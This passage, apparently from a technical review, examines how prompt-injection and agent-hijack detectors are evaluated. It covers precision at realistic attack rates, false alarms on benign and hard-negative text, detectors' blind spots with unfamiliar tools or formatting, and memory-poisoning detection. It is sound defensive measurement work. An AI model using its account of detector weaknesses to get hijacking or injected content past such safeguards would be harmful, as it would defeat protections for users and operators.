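An AUROC of 0.879 means that a randomly chosen benign session scores higher than a randomly chosen hijacked one about 12% of the time. At an attack rate of 2%, there are 49 benign sessions for each hijacked one, so on average about six of them score higher than it does. Of every 1,000 sessions at that rate, the regression on behaviour and tool counts flags 15 of the 20 hijacked ones and 188 benign ones, or about twelve false alarms for each true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision is 0.4%.

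The 2% rate is probably too high. Abbasi and colleagues did not base their range of 1% to 10% on any measurement of real attacks, and the size of their test set determined the range's lower end. The rate counts only sessions that an attacker took over, not every session with an injection on a page. If an agent reads 100 pages per session, one page in 1,000 has an injection and 2% of injections succeed, then about one session in 500 is hijacked, or 0.2%.

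Precision also depends on the mix of benign sessions the agent produces. At the same threshold, the regression on behaviour and tool counts flags 11.8% of the ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. When 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 11.7% if all benign sessions are ordinary, 7.6% with the test set's mix (27% hard negatives) and 3.9% if all are hard negatives. Changing the attack rate threefold would have about the same effect. A precision figure at a realistic attack rate is therefore incomplete without a description of the benign sessions.

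**AlignmentCheck**, which Meta released as part of its LlamaFirewall security tools, was not trained on AgentDrift, unlike some of the other detectors. It is a prompt that instructs a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions so far, whether the latest action serves a goal the user never set. It flags a session if it flags any action. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with two language models of their own choice, so the results apply to the released prompt and not to Meta's product as deployed.

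They also ran it on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, an older benchmark in which agents handle office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. There the two versions have almost the same AUROC, 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Sonnet 5.5. But the Llama version flags 17.3% of benign sessions and the Sonnet version 3.8%, so their precisions at a 2% attack rate are 9.6% and 32%. The AUROCs are so close because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold each model uses to flag a session. The 32% is uncertain, with an interval from 20% to 59%, because AgentDojo supplied only 392 benign sessions. On AgentDrift, the same prompt and Sonnet model have a precision of 5.4%.

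The regression on words raised no false alarms on 825 test sessions, so its precision stays high even when only 2% of sessions are hijacked. A second text-based detector, which turns each step into a vector, did nearly as well, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Neither seems to have learned what a hijacked agent does. A language model wrote AgentDrift's sessions using a different template for each category, and the templates left traces in the wording. For example, the token "2026" occurs in 74% of the benign training sessions but only 5% of the hijacked ones, so the regression treats it as evidence that a session is benign. Removing all digits barely changes the regression's score because many other words also indicate the category.

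When Abbasi and colleagues tested the detectors on AgentDojo, every detector trained on AgentDrift ranked sessions no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The regression on words flagged nothing. When they trained it on AgentDojo instead, its AUROC there was 0.996, but AgentDojo has its own shortcut, since five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of its hijacked sessions and in none of its benign ones. If a detector's precision stays high after the recalculation, the test data may be the reason, because the formula corrects for the attack rate but not for a measured false-alarm rate that is too low.

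False-alarm rates can also rise steeply when the language and tasks stay the same. When the team hid the names of all known tools at test time, to imitate an agent with unfamiliar tools, the neural network's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Even if it detected every attack, its precision at a 2% attack rate would be below 3%. Training it with some tool names randomly hidden kept its false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%.

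The precisions in the table show that a detector can have a good AUROC on a test set that is half attacks, yet more than 90% of its alarms can be false even at a high attack rate. They don't show how the audited detectors would perform, because they come from simple detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained, one of which is a reconstruction of a published design.

### A defence of balanced test sets

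A benchmark designer could argue that nothing is wrong with the test sets, because readers can use Bayes' theorem to calculate precision from the reported detection rate, the false-alarm rate and their own attack rate. A recruiter's agent and a general shopping agent face attack rates that may differ a thousandfold, so any precision a paper reported would be wrong for most of its readers. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) also treats precision as a function of an attack rate that need not match the test set's.

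Several papers on injection detectors meet this standard. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu and colleagues report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for every detector. These rates imply that if one passage in 1,000 is an attack, about 20% of PromptArmor's alarms would be real, though that estimate rests on just three false alarms. *LongPIBench* (2026) and *PVDetector* (2026) report the false-alarm rate and the share of missed attacks, from which readers can calculate the detection rate. Liu also reports the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

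Precision from a balanced test set is nearly as useful, provided that readers know the set is balanced. Dividing the precision by its difference from 100% gives the likelihood ratio. The smaller WARD model has a precision of 99.07%, so its ratio is 99.07 / 0.93, or about 107. If one page in 1,000 contains an attack, the odds that a flagged page is an attack are 107 to 999, which is a precision of just under 10%. The method doesn't work for the larger WebAgentGuard, whose published precision is 100%. The formula keeps it at 100% however rare attacks become, but only because 500 benign pages were too few to produce a false alarm.

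So the defence holds for someone who reads the results tables carefully, but less well for the results that authors and companies present first. The abstract of *BrowseSafe++* reports that BrowseSafe-Guard has a higher F1 than frontier models and describes its false-alarm rate as low without giving the number. The introduction gives the number and reports that even the best prompted model flags about one benign page in seven. Cao and colleagues' abstract claims "nearly perfect recall" and low false-positive rates, also without figures. That recall comes partly from VPI-Bench and the EIA samples, which contain no benign items. The introduction to *WebAgentGuard*, by Chen, Cao and colleagues, also leads with a recall of nearly 100%, and the paper's results tables have no column for false alarms. Of the eleven evaluations in Abbasi and colleagues' audit, eight report some form of F1 and four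 report a false-alarm rate.

The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports detection rates of 91% for the company's detector, 85% for GPT-5 and 35% for Prompt Guard 2. Those percentages match the published F1 scores, and the article's chart is labelled F1. The actual detection rates were 84%, 79% and 22%. Anyone applying Bayes' theorem to the company's detector would need to use 84% instead of 91%, and would still need a false-alarm rate.

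Companies that sell detectors advertise false-positive rates, which are the more useful figures if they are accurate. The security company Lakera gives a rate of 0.16% on its product page for Lakera Guard, and claims 0.01% in production in *The leading security platform to secure your AI future*. If one item in 1,000 is an attack, precision is at most 38% at the first rate and 91% at the second, even for a detector that catches every attack. A buyer would need to know which traffic each rate refers to and who decided which alarms in production were false.

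The defence also assumes that readers who need the precision will calculate it. Bar-Hillel's volunteers were given both the base rate and the witness's accuracy, and they mostly ignored the base rate. Readers of a detection paper first have to find the attack rate elsewhere. Even if every reader understands F1, a developer who uses balanced F1 to select models and thresholds can end up with the wrong detector for rare attacks, as the two Markdown thresholds show.

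Reporting precision at several stated attack rates would remedy this and takes little work. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports its detectors' precision at three rates, down to one in 1,000, and Abbasi and colleagues recommend the practice, along with a description of the benign items. Readers can then use the rate closest to their own, which answers the objection that no single attack rate suits everyone.

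Abbasi and colleagues compare detectors without fixing a threshold, using a method from *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019). It computes average precision over all thresholds as if attacks occurred at a chosen rate, which makes results comparable across test sets with different proportions of attacks. The regression on behaviour and tool counts scores 0.52 at an attack rate of 10% and 0.16 at 1%, compared with about 0.10 and 0.01 for random scores. Like AUROC, the measure averages over thresholds that an operator would never use, so it cannot replace precision at the operator's actual threshold.

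## Whether benchmark benign samples resemble what agents read

The precisions recomputed for rare attacks still use the false-alarm rate measured on each benchmark's own benign items, but Axelsson's formula requires the rate on the pages the agent will read. For the hijack detectors Abbasi and colleagues tested, changing only the mix of benign sessions shifted precision about as much as a threefold change in the attack rate.

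An agent's benign traffic is a mixture, and its overall false-alarm rate is a weighted average. If a share w₁ of the benign items is of one kind, on which the false-alarm rate is FPR₁, and so on for the other kinds, then

FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + …

A detector's overall false-positive rate depends on the mix of text it checks, which the benchmark's designers choose for the test and the user's habits determine in practice. In *WAInjectBench*, for instance, Liu and colleagues found that DataSentinel flags 3.5% of benign emails and messages, 2.0% of comments, 0.5% of interface text and no captions. Its overall rate is only 1.08% because more than half of the benign passages are interface text. For an agent that reads only mail, the rate would be about three times as high, assuming that its mail resembles the test emails. Liu and colleagues concede that these emails may not be realistic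 for web agents.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per passage or per page. The benign comments in the same benchmark come from 120 pages, with an average of 6.7 passages per page. At least one of the five text detectors raises an alarm on 2.5% of these passages. Liu and colleagues calculate that this corresponds to about 15.5% of pages if the errors are independent.

### Easy negatives, hard negatives and clean copies

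Easy negatives are ordinary texts that have little in common with an attack, such as product captions or work emails. Most of what an agent reads is probably like this, so a realistic test needs many of them. But a detector can classify all of them correctly even if it only reacts to a few suspicious words. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that detectors tested only on attacks and ordinary text may look strong while blocking realistic requests.

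Hard negatives resemble attacks and expose that shortcut. Designers pick them for their difficulty, so the false-alarm rate on them measures a weakness of the detector. We can't use that rate in Axelsson's formula without knowing how common such samples are in what agents read.

Clean copies of attacked pages, such as the controls in BrowseSafe++, can be easy or hard, depending on the page.

A detector can raise few false alarms on one kind of negative sample and many on another. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that plant false entries in an agent's memory. Its developers first measured false alarms on sessions in which an attack was present but had failed. When they later ran it on sessions with no attack, it flagged 52% to 58% of them in three of four retrieval settings. It flagged every benign session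 in which the agent looked something up in memory before sending a message, which some models routinely do.

### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

Researchers call it "over-defence" when a detector flags harmless text because of its wording. Li and Liu (2024) built the best-known test for it, NotInject, in *InjecGuard*. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in known injections than in ordinary requests, and had GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise discard the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these trigger words. In a typical error outside the test set, Protect AI's detector flagged a question about whether the user can ignore a warning in some code.

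| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Other benign text flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Every sentence in NotInject is benign, so a program that never raises an alarm would score 100%. It is therefore misleading to describe an accuracy below 60% as close to random guessing, as Li and Liu do. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, scores close to 100% on NotInject but misses 72% of attacks.

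To train InjecGuard, Li and Liu fed an earlier version of the model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 benign texts containing the flagged tokens, added these texts to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. It then flagged 13% of NotInject sentences, down from 36%, and detected slightly more attacks.

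Some recent general safety classifiers do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives results for several, two of which flag none of the sentences. The worst, Granite, flags 1.8% of those with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. These classifiers detect many kinds of harmful content, so their low rates don't show that specialised injection detectors have improved as much.

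Li and Liu warn that their sentences may not cover the variety of real benign text, especially in fields such as healthcare and finance, and that NotInject may therefore understate the problem there.

### Real questions about security

*PIDS-Bench*, which Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim published in September 2026, uses hard negatives from two sources. They searched three public collections of chat requests and instructions for prompts about topics such as security, system prompts and model behaviour, and took 872 benign ones. The other 600 were written for the test, in categories such as red-team exercises and guardrail design. Two annotators judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was benign, and they agreed on 199.

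Their best detector, a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, has an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test set and flags 1.2% of the benign prompts there. But it flags 31% of the prompts from public collections and 48% of the purpose-written ones. Among the public prompts, it flags 59% of those with an explicit instruction, such as a request to play a role, and 25% of the rest.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because the detector gives many hard negatives high scores. In one training run, 32% of them scored 0.9 or higher. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three detectors and found none that combined an F1 of at least 0.95 with a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. The lowest average false-alarm rates at that F1 were 23%, 24% and 28%.

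To meet the F1 condition of 0.95, a detector has to catch at least 90% of the attacks, which make up 53% of the ordinary test set, even if it raises no false alarms. Operators who accept more missed attacks have more options. When Shire and Kim used the hard negatives' labels to choose the threshold, another of their detectors, based on DistilBERT, met the 10% target on the full set of hard negatives while catching 79% of attacks.

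They also tried to fix this by adding 419 purpose-written hard negatives to the training data. None of these appear in the test.

| Share of hard negatives flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, purpose-written prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3, prompts from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, purpose-written prompts | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, prompts from public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

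DistilBERT's improvement on public prompts is not statistically significant across the five training runs. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no systematic difference. Adding hard negatives from the public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim did not try it.

If the test had contained only purpose-written prompts, over-defence would have seemed solved. The same could happen on web-page benchmarks whose training and test pages come from one collection, because the detector may have learned what that collection's benign pages look like.

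Shire and Kim calculate that the DeBERTa-v3 detector's precision is 0.893 with 90 benign prompts for every 10 attacks, 0.431 at 99 to 1 and 0.070 at 999 to 1. These precisions imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%, close to the rate on the ordinary benign prompts. At the same thresholds, the detector flags 33% of the security-related prompts from the public collections. The table below uses the mixture formula to add prompts like these.

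| Benign prompts that are security-related | Precision at 90:10 | At 99:1 | At 999:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond those in the ordinary test set | 89% | 43% | 7.0% |
| 10% | 71% | 18% | 2.2% |
| All | 25% | 3% | 0.3% |

Shire and Kim designed the stress sets to provoke false alarms, and they state that the results do not estimate the false-alarm rate in deployment. Estimating that rate would require knowing what share of the text an agent reads resembles these prompts. The share may be close to zero for a shopping agent, but it could be more than half for an agent that helps a security team. The benchmark also tests English prompts, not web pages.

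Not all detectors flag as many as a third of the public prompts. ProtectAI v2, used as released, flags 8.3% of them and catches 86% of the attacks in the ordinary test set, but it flags 41% of the purpose-written prompts.

Detectors can flag benign text even when it doesn't mention security. DistilBERT flagged about 25% of texts from European Court of Human Rights cases, although this rate varied widely between training runs. A simpler detector based on word frequencies also flagged 25% of them. Both flagged 3% or less of medical, financial and programming texts.

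### Replayed tool outputs

In October 2026, Liu tested released detectors on the text that an agent's tools return. AgentDojo includes a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any injections, which produced 339 outputs from 97 tasks. These outputs are benign by construction, so nobody has to judge whether they contain an attack. The same method produced 1,533 outputs from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

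Liu created attack samples by planting injections in the data and replaying the same calls, then labeled any output that differed from its clean version as injected. An earlier attempt to find injected outputs by searching for the attack text had failed because AgentDojo changes line breaks when it formats the data, which left many attacks labeled "benign". Such mislabeling inflates the measured false-alarm rate.

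The fifteen detectors flagged from none to over 90% of the benign outputs. The table shows nine of them at their default thresholds. For the last column, Liu instead set each threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate on the AgentDojo test.

| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | τ-bench outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% |
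| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0% | 61.1% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0% | 73.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 69.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 60.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0% | 0.7% | 82.2% |

"Ordinary text" here means excerpts from emails, educational web pages and the README files that describe software projects. False-alarm rates on this text did not predict those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 is the clearest case, because three of the studies tested it:

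| Benign items | Flagged by ProtectAI v2 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.5% | Liu |
| Business emails | 1.2% | Liu |
| Security-related prompts from public collections | 8.3% | *PIDS-Bench* |
| README files | 9.8% | Liu |
| AgentDojo tool outputs | 30.1% | Liu |
| Purpose-written hard negatives | 41.0% | *PIDS-Bench* |
| NotInject | 43.4% | Li and Liu |
| τ-bench tool outputs | 66.9% | Liu |

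The false-alarm rate on AgentDojo outputs is 60 times the rate on web pages. That difference lowers the odds that an alarm is real as much as making attacks 60 times rarer would. The uncertainty about the false-alarm rate can therefore be almost as large as the uncertainty about the attack rate, which spans a factor of about 100 for a general-purpose web agent.

The false-positive rate is highest on shop and airline records, which nobody designed to be difficult. According to Liu, the outputs that detectors wrongly flag contain no instructions. A person's sense of what resembles an attack is evidently a poor guide to what detectors flag.

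Formatting causes some of the false alarms. PIGuard flags 24.6% of README excerpts, but only 5.6% after the markup is removed. In a related test, removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs lowers PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection. The DeBERTa-v3 detector in *PIDS-Bench* flagged 72% of hard negatives wrapped in JSON, compared with 38% of the full set without wrapping. This is one more reason to measure false alarms in the page format that the web agent uses.

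PIGuard also shows how training data can distort a score. It appears to be InjecGuard under a newer name, since both gave identical scores on everything Liu tested. Its developers trained it specifically to avoid false alarms, yet it flags nearly 30% of AgentDojo outputs. On BIPIA, an older benchmark that plants injections in emails, tables and programming answers, it flags 0.2% of benign items at its default threshold. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it catches 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks and 2.1% of AgentDojo's.

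Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data, including 31% of the benchmark's clean emails. The test used only attacks absent from that data, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of text. The detection rate on AgentDojo is low partly because some benign outputs get extremely high scores, so a threshold that lets 99% of benign outputs through also lets nearly every attack through.

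Training on the attacks did not help PIGuard much. Its training data also include 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with an attack that was not in the data.

### Detectors with almost no false alarms

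The same experiment contains good evidence that a low false-alarm rate can carry over. Five of the fifteen detectors flagged less than 1% of benign outputs on both agent benchmarks. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on the 1,872 outputs, and the larger one flagged 0.6% of AgentDojo's and none of τ-bench's. Horizon-Labs, a detector released in 2026 for text that reaches agents, flagged none of AgentDojo's and 0.7% of τ-bench's.

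These detectors catch most attacks while raising few false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Horizon-Labs catches 82% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 catch between 58% and 69% on each benchmark.

Horizon-Labs was trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the relevant training data and found none of the attacks from the three benchmarks, so memorisation is unlikely to explain Horizon-Labs's results. However, the search could find only exact copies. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no training on agent data, so such training may not be necessary for a low false-alarm rate.

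Existing benchmarks were roughly accurate about how often Prompt Guard 2 raises false alarms on this kind of text. The detector flags 0.41% of the benign passages in WAInjectBench. Benchmarks can even overestimate the false-alarm rate, as WARD-Test did for the smaller WARD model.

The detectors' rankings by false alarms were also fairly similar on the two agent benchmarks, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67 (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). Their rankings by detection at a 1% false-alarm rate were less similar, with a τ of 0.28. A developer who measures false alarms on one set of tool outputs therefore gets some indication of which detectors will over-flag a different set, at least if both sets consist of structured records.

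The low rates are less certain to hold for web agents. AgentDojo and τ-bench return tidy synthetic records, and Liu expects real HTML pages and long documents to give different absolute numbers. Prompt Guard 2 is also sensitive to subject matter. In *PIDS-Bench*, it flags 10% of the security-related prompts from public collections and 22% of the purpose-written ones. False alarms might therefore be a daily event for a security researcher but very rare for a user whose agent mostly reads order records.

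### Do clean copies overstate or understate false alarms?

BrowseSafe-Guard's false-alarm rate of 1.35% on HTML comes from tests on clean copies of attacked pages. There are reasons to think the rate would be lower in ordinary browsing, and other reasons to think it would be higher.

The benchmark's pages come from places where injections occur, and even without the injection they may contain instructions or discuss AI. Chen and colleagues took 31% of their pairs from news sites and blogs, 17% from shared documents and 14% from forums. Search results make up 1.8% and checkout pages 0.5%, although an agent that shops for its user presumably reads many of both. If those pages are easier to classify, the benchmark overstates the false-alarm rate on them.

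On the other hand, the selection removed many of the pages most likely to cause false alarms. About 95% of the suspicious pages from the agent's logs failed the vote on whether they contained an injection, and many of them must have been harmless pages that the agent's own classifier had wrongly flagged. They would have been good hard negatives, and leaving them out probably makes the benchmark too easy.

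A later check by Chen and colleagues had a similar effect, because it kept a pair only if a model judged the clean copy benign in all four page formats. This check and another, which required the injection to be visible in every format, together removed about 27% of the remaining pairs. Chen and colleagues don't report how many were removed because the clean copy looked suspicious.

The judge in that step seems to have been Claude Sonnet 5, yet the same model, used as a detector, flags 25% of the clean HTML pages. The detection prompt differs from the one used for checking, which may explain the discrepancy. A prompted model's false-alarm rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

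Rewriting the pages for privacy added another difference from the real web. Unlike the prompted models, BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on thousands of clean pages rewritten this way, so it could have learned their style.

For the prompted models, the errors could cancel out or make the measured rates too high or too low. For BrowseSafe-Guard, 1.35% is more likely to be too low than too high on unfamiliar pages, because hard-negative training in *PIDS-Bench* helped little with prompts from other sources. Testing on a random sample of unaltered, human-checked pages that the commercial agent had read would answer the question for that agent's users. Chen and colleagues report no false-alarm rate on such a sample.

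## Measuring very low false-alarm rates

Testing on a random sample of the pages an agent reads would avoid unrepresentative benign items, but the sample would have to be large. If one page in 1,000 contains an attack, a detector needs a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for most of its alarms to be real. If one page in 100,000 does, the rate has to be below 0.001%, and no web-agent benchmark has enough benign items to confirm a rate that low.

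### What a test without false alarms proves

Suppose a detector with a true false-alarm rate p screens n independent benign items. It raises no false alarms with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a detector raises no false alarms on n benign items, testers can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies the rule to several test sets and shows the precision a detector would have if its false-alarm rate were at that limit and it caught every attack.

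| Benign items | Number | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate | Precision at the limit, 1 attack in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard | 500 | 0.60% | 14% | 0.2% |
| AgentDojo and τ-bench outputs | 1,872 | 0.16% | 38% | 0.6% |
| WAInjectBench, text | 2,707 | 0.11% | 47% | 0.9% |
| BrowseSafe++, one page format | 9,175 | 0.033% | 75% | 3% |
| A hypothetical larger set | 300,000 | 0.001% | 99% | 50% |

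So although the larger WebAgentGuard model has a published precision of 100%, its precision could be 14% when one page in 1,000 is an attack. Confirming that a detector meets Axelsson's limit of one false alarm in 100,000 events would require testing it on about 300,000 benign items without a false alarm.

Most detectors do raise a few false alarms. *WAInjectBench* reports that PromptArmor flagged three of 2,707 benign passages, two of them among 806 comments and one among 1,502 interface texts. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.11%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.32%. If one passage in 1,000 is an attack and PromptArmor detects 27.7% of attacks, its precision is 20% at the measured false-alarm rate, 55% at the lower end of the interval and 8% at the upper end. The detection rate is also uncertain, by about three percentage points either way, but that moves precision only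 between 18% and 22%.

The width of the interval relative to the rate depends mainly on the number of false alarms, not on the number of benign items. With three false alarms, the highest plausible rate is about fourteen times the lowest. BrowseSafe-Guard raised about 124 on the HTML pages of BrowseSafe++, so its rate of 1.35% is known to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Lower rates take more benign items to measure. To know a rate to within 20% of its value, testers need about 100 false alarms, which takes about 100,000 benign items at a rate of 0.1% and ten million at 0.001%.

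These intervals are too narrow if the items resemble each other. The 806 comments in WAInjectBench come from 120 pages, and its 722 benign screenshots show 361 pages, each once with and once without numbered boxes around the clickable elements. A detector that wrongly flags one version of a page will often flag the other, so the 722 screenshots provide less information than 722 independent ones would.

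### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

One way to compare detectors for rare attacks is to fix a low false-alarm rate α and report how many attacks each detector catches there:

TPR at α = the highest TPR(t) among thresholds t with FPR(t) ≤ α

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure because there is far more benign traffic than attack traffic. Its benchmark covers chat requests and prompts from applications that combine instructions with outside data. It treats all chat requests as benign, since users are unlikely to attack themselves. The paper compares its own detector with released ones at four false-alarm rates, using about 24,000 test items.

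| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa-v3 | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

Despite its near-perfect AUROC of 0.998, this detector misses a third of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If one item in 1,000 is an attack, the detector's precision at the four false-alarm rates is 9%, 15%, 40% and 49%. At 49%, nearly half of its alarms are real, but it loses half of its detections.

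The common choice of α = 1% is too high for attacks this rare, because even a detector that catches every attack has a precision of only 9%. Lower rates are hard to measure with a sample this small. At 0.05%, at most 12 of the 24,000 test items can be false alarms, or about six if half of the items are benign, so the result depends on the scores of a few items. InjecGuard beats Prompt Guard at 1%, loses at 0.1% and wins again at 0.05%, but the last reversal may be chance. Jacob and colleagues also found that their own results at extremely low rates varied with the split between training and validation data.

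Some detectors can't reach a low false-alarm rate because they give the maximum score to too many benign items. This is why the DeBERTa version of PromptShield has a zero in the last column. Prompt Guard's threshold had to be 0.99988 to bring its rate down to about 1%.

Liu and colleagues report the same measure at 0.5%, 1% and 5% for four detectors with adjustable thresholds. The best of them at 1%, a classifier on image embeddings, catches 6.3% of attack images. JailGuard catches 0.45%, less than random guessing would. (The column headings in their results give the last two rates as 0.1% and 0.01%, but this must be a slip. Detection rises from column to column, and 0.01% of the benign samples is less than one item.)

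Like AUROC, the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the attack rate, but it does depend on which attacks and benign items the test set contains. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Prompt Guard detected 71% of attacks in Meta's own tests and 12.8% in Jacob and colleagues' test. Part of the difference may be because Jacob and colleagues, after consulting the developers, counted Prompt Guard's "jailbreak" label as an injection alarm.

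### Why thresholds do not carry over

To use a published detection rate at 0.1% false alarms, an operator needs a threshold that produces 0.1% false alarms on their own traffic. The benchmark provides only a cutoff score, such as 0.97, and the share of benign items that score above it depends on the text.

Jacob and colleagues set their detector's thresholds on application data and then applied them to chat requests. They tested two versions of the detector, one trained on both kinds of data and one trained without chat data.

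| False-alarm rate on application data | On chat, trained with chat | On chat, trained without chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.61% | 2.15% |
| 0.5% | 1.03% | 1.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.38% |
| 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.32% |

For the version without chat training, the false-alarm rate doubles at the loosest threshold and rises more than sixfold at the strictest. A simple model shows why the rate rises by a larger factor at strict thresholds. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution, and benign text at a new site scores half a standard deviation higher on average. A threshold that flagged 10% of benign items would then flag 22%, about twice as many, while one that flagged 0.1% would flag 0.48%, nearly five times as many.

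Chance adds to the error even when the text stays the same. If testers set the threshold so that the detector flags exactly ten of 10,000 benign items, the measured rate is 0.1% by construction, but the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.17%.

Jacob and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same items they used to report results, which they regret, and they recommend using a separate validation set. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) list this practice as a common error in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*. They add that real network traffic is so diverse that operators may struggle to reproduce an operating point chosen from a test-set ROC curve. Retraining also makes an old threshold obsolete. In *PIDS-Bench*, the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs of the same DeBERTa-v3 detector.

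An operator therefore has to set the threshold on one sample of local benign traffic and then measure the false-alarm rate on another.

### Measures that include the attack rate

Security researchers have known about the base-rate problem since Axelsson, but they do not always allow for it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, on subjects such as malware and network intrusion. It found the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% of the papers and unsuitable performance measures in 33%. It also surveyed the papers' authors, and of the 49 who replied, 77% agreed that the fallacy is frequent in security papers and 46% thought it easy to avoid. The review gave papers the benefit of the doubt, which may explain some of the gap between 10% and 77%.

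Arp and colleagues recommend precision and detection rate for rare attacks, but warn that both can mislead if the test set contains too many attacks. This is true only of precision, because the detection rate doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks. For such test sets they suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient, but it has the same problem as precision. Their other suggestion, computing the area under the ROC curve only up to a tolerable false-alarm rate, avoids this dependence on the proportion of attacks.

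**Reweighted precision.** *Master your Metrics with Calibration* corrects the counts themselves. If attacks make up a share π of the test set and the operator expects a share π₀, each false alarm gets a weight w:

precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

Precision is TP / (TP + w × FP), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alarms. This is Bayes' theorem in another form. PromptArmor caught 274 of 991 attacks in WAInjectBench and raised three false alarms. For π₀ = 0.1%, w is about 366, so precision is 274 / (274 + 3 × 366), or 20%. Each false alarm changes this result considerably. Precision would have been 16% with four false alarms and 27% with two.

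An older way to get the same result is to discard items at random until the test set has the desired mix, and average over many repetitions. On a set of credit card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, the reweighting formula and an average of 1,000 random samples gave nearly identical results. Reweighting takes less computation and keeps all the attacks. Testers who discarded attacks until BrowseSafe++ had one per 1,000 pages would keep only about nine of its 9,175 attacks in each repetition.

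Reweighted average precision, which Abbasi and colleagues use for hijacked agent sessions, extends this to all thresholds t₁, t₂, …, from the strictest to the loosest:

AP at π₀ = Σₖ (TPR(tₖ) − TPR(tₖ₋₁)) × precision(tₖ; π₀)

Each step adds the share of attacks newly caught, multiplied by the precision at that threshold. The measure also helps with monitoring. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* describes a fraud detector whose average precision fell over time while fraud became rarer. The operators could not tell from the unweighted measure whether the detector had become worse. Holding π₀ constant removes this ambiguity.

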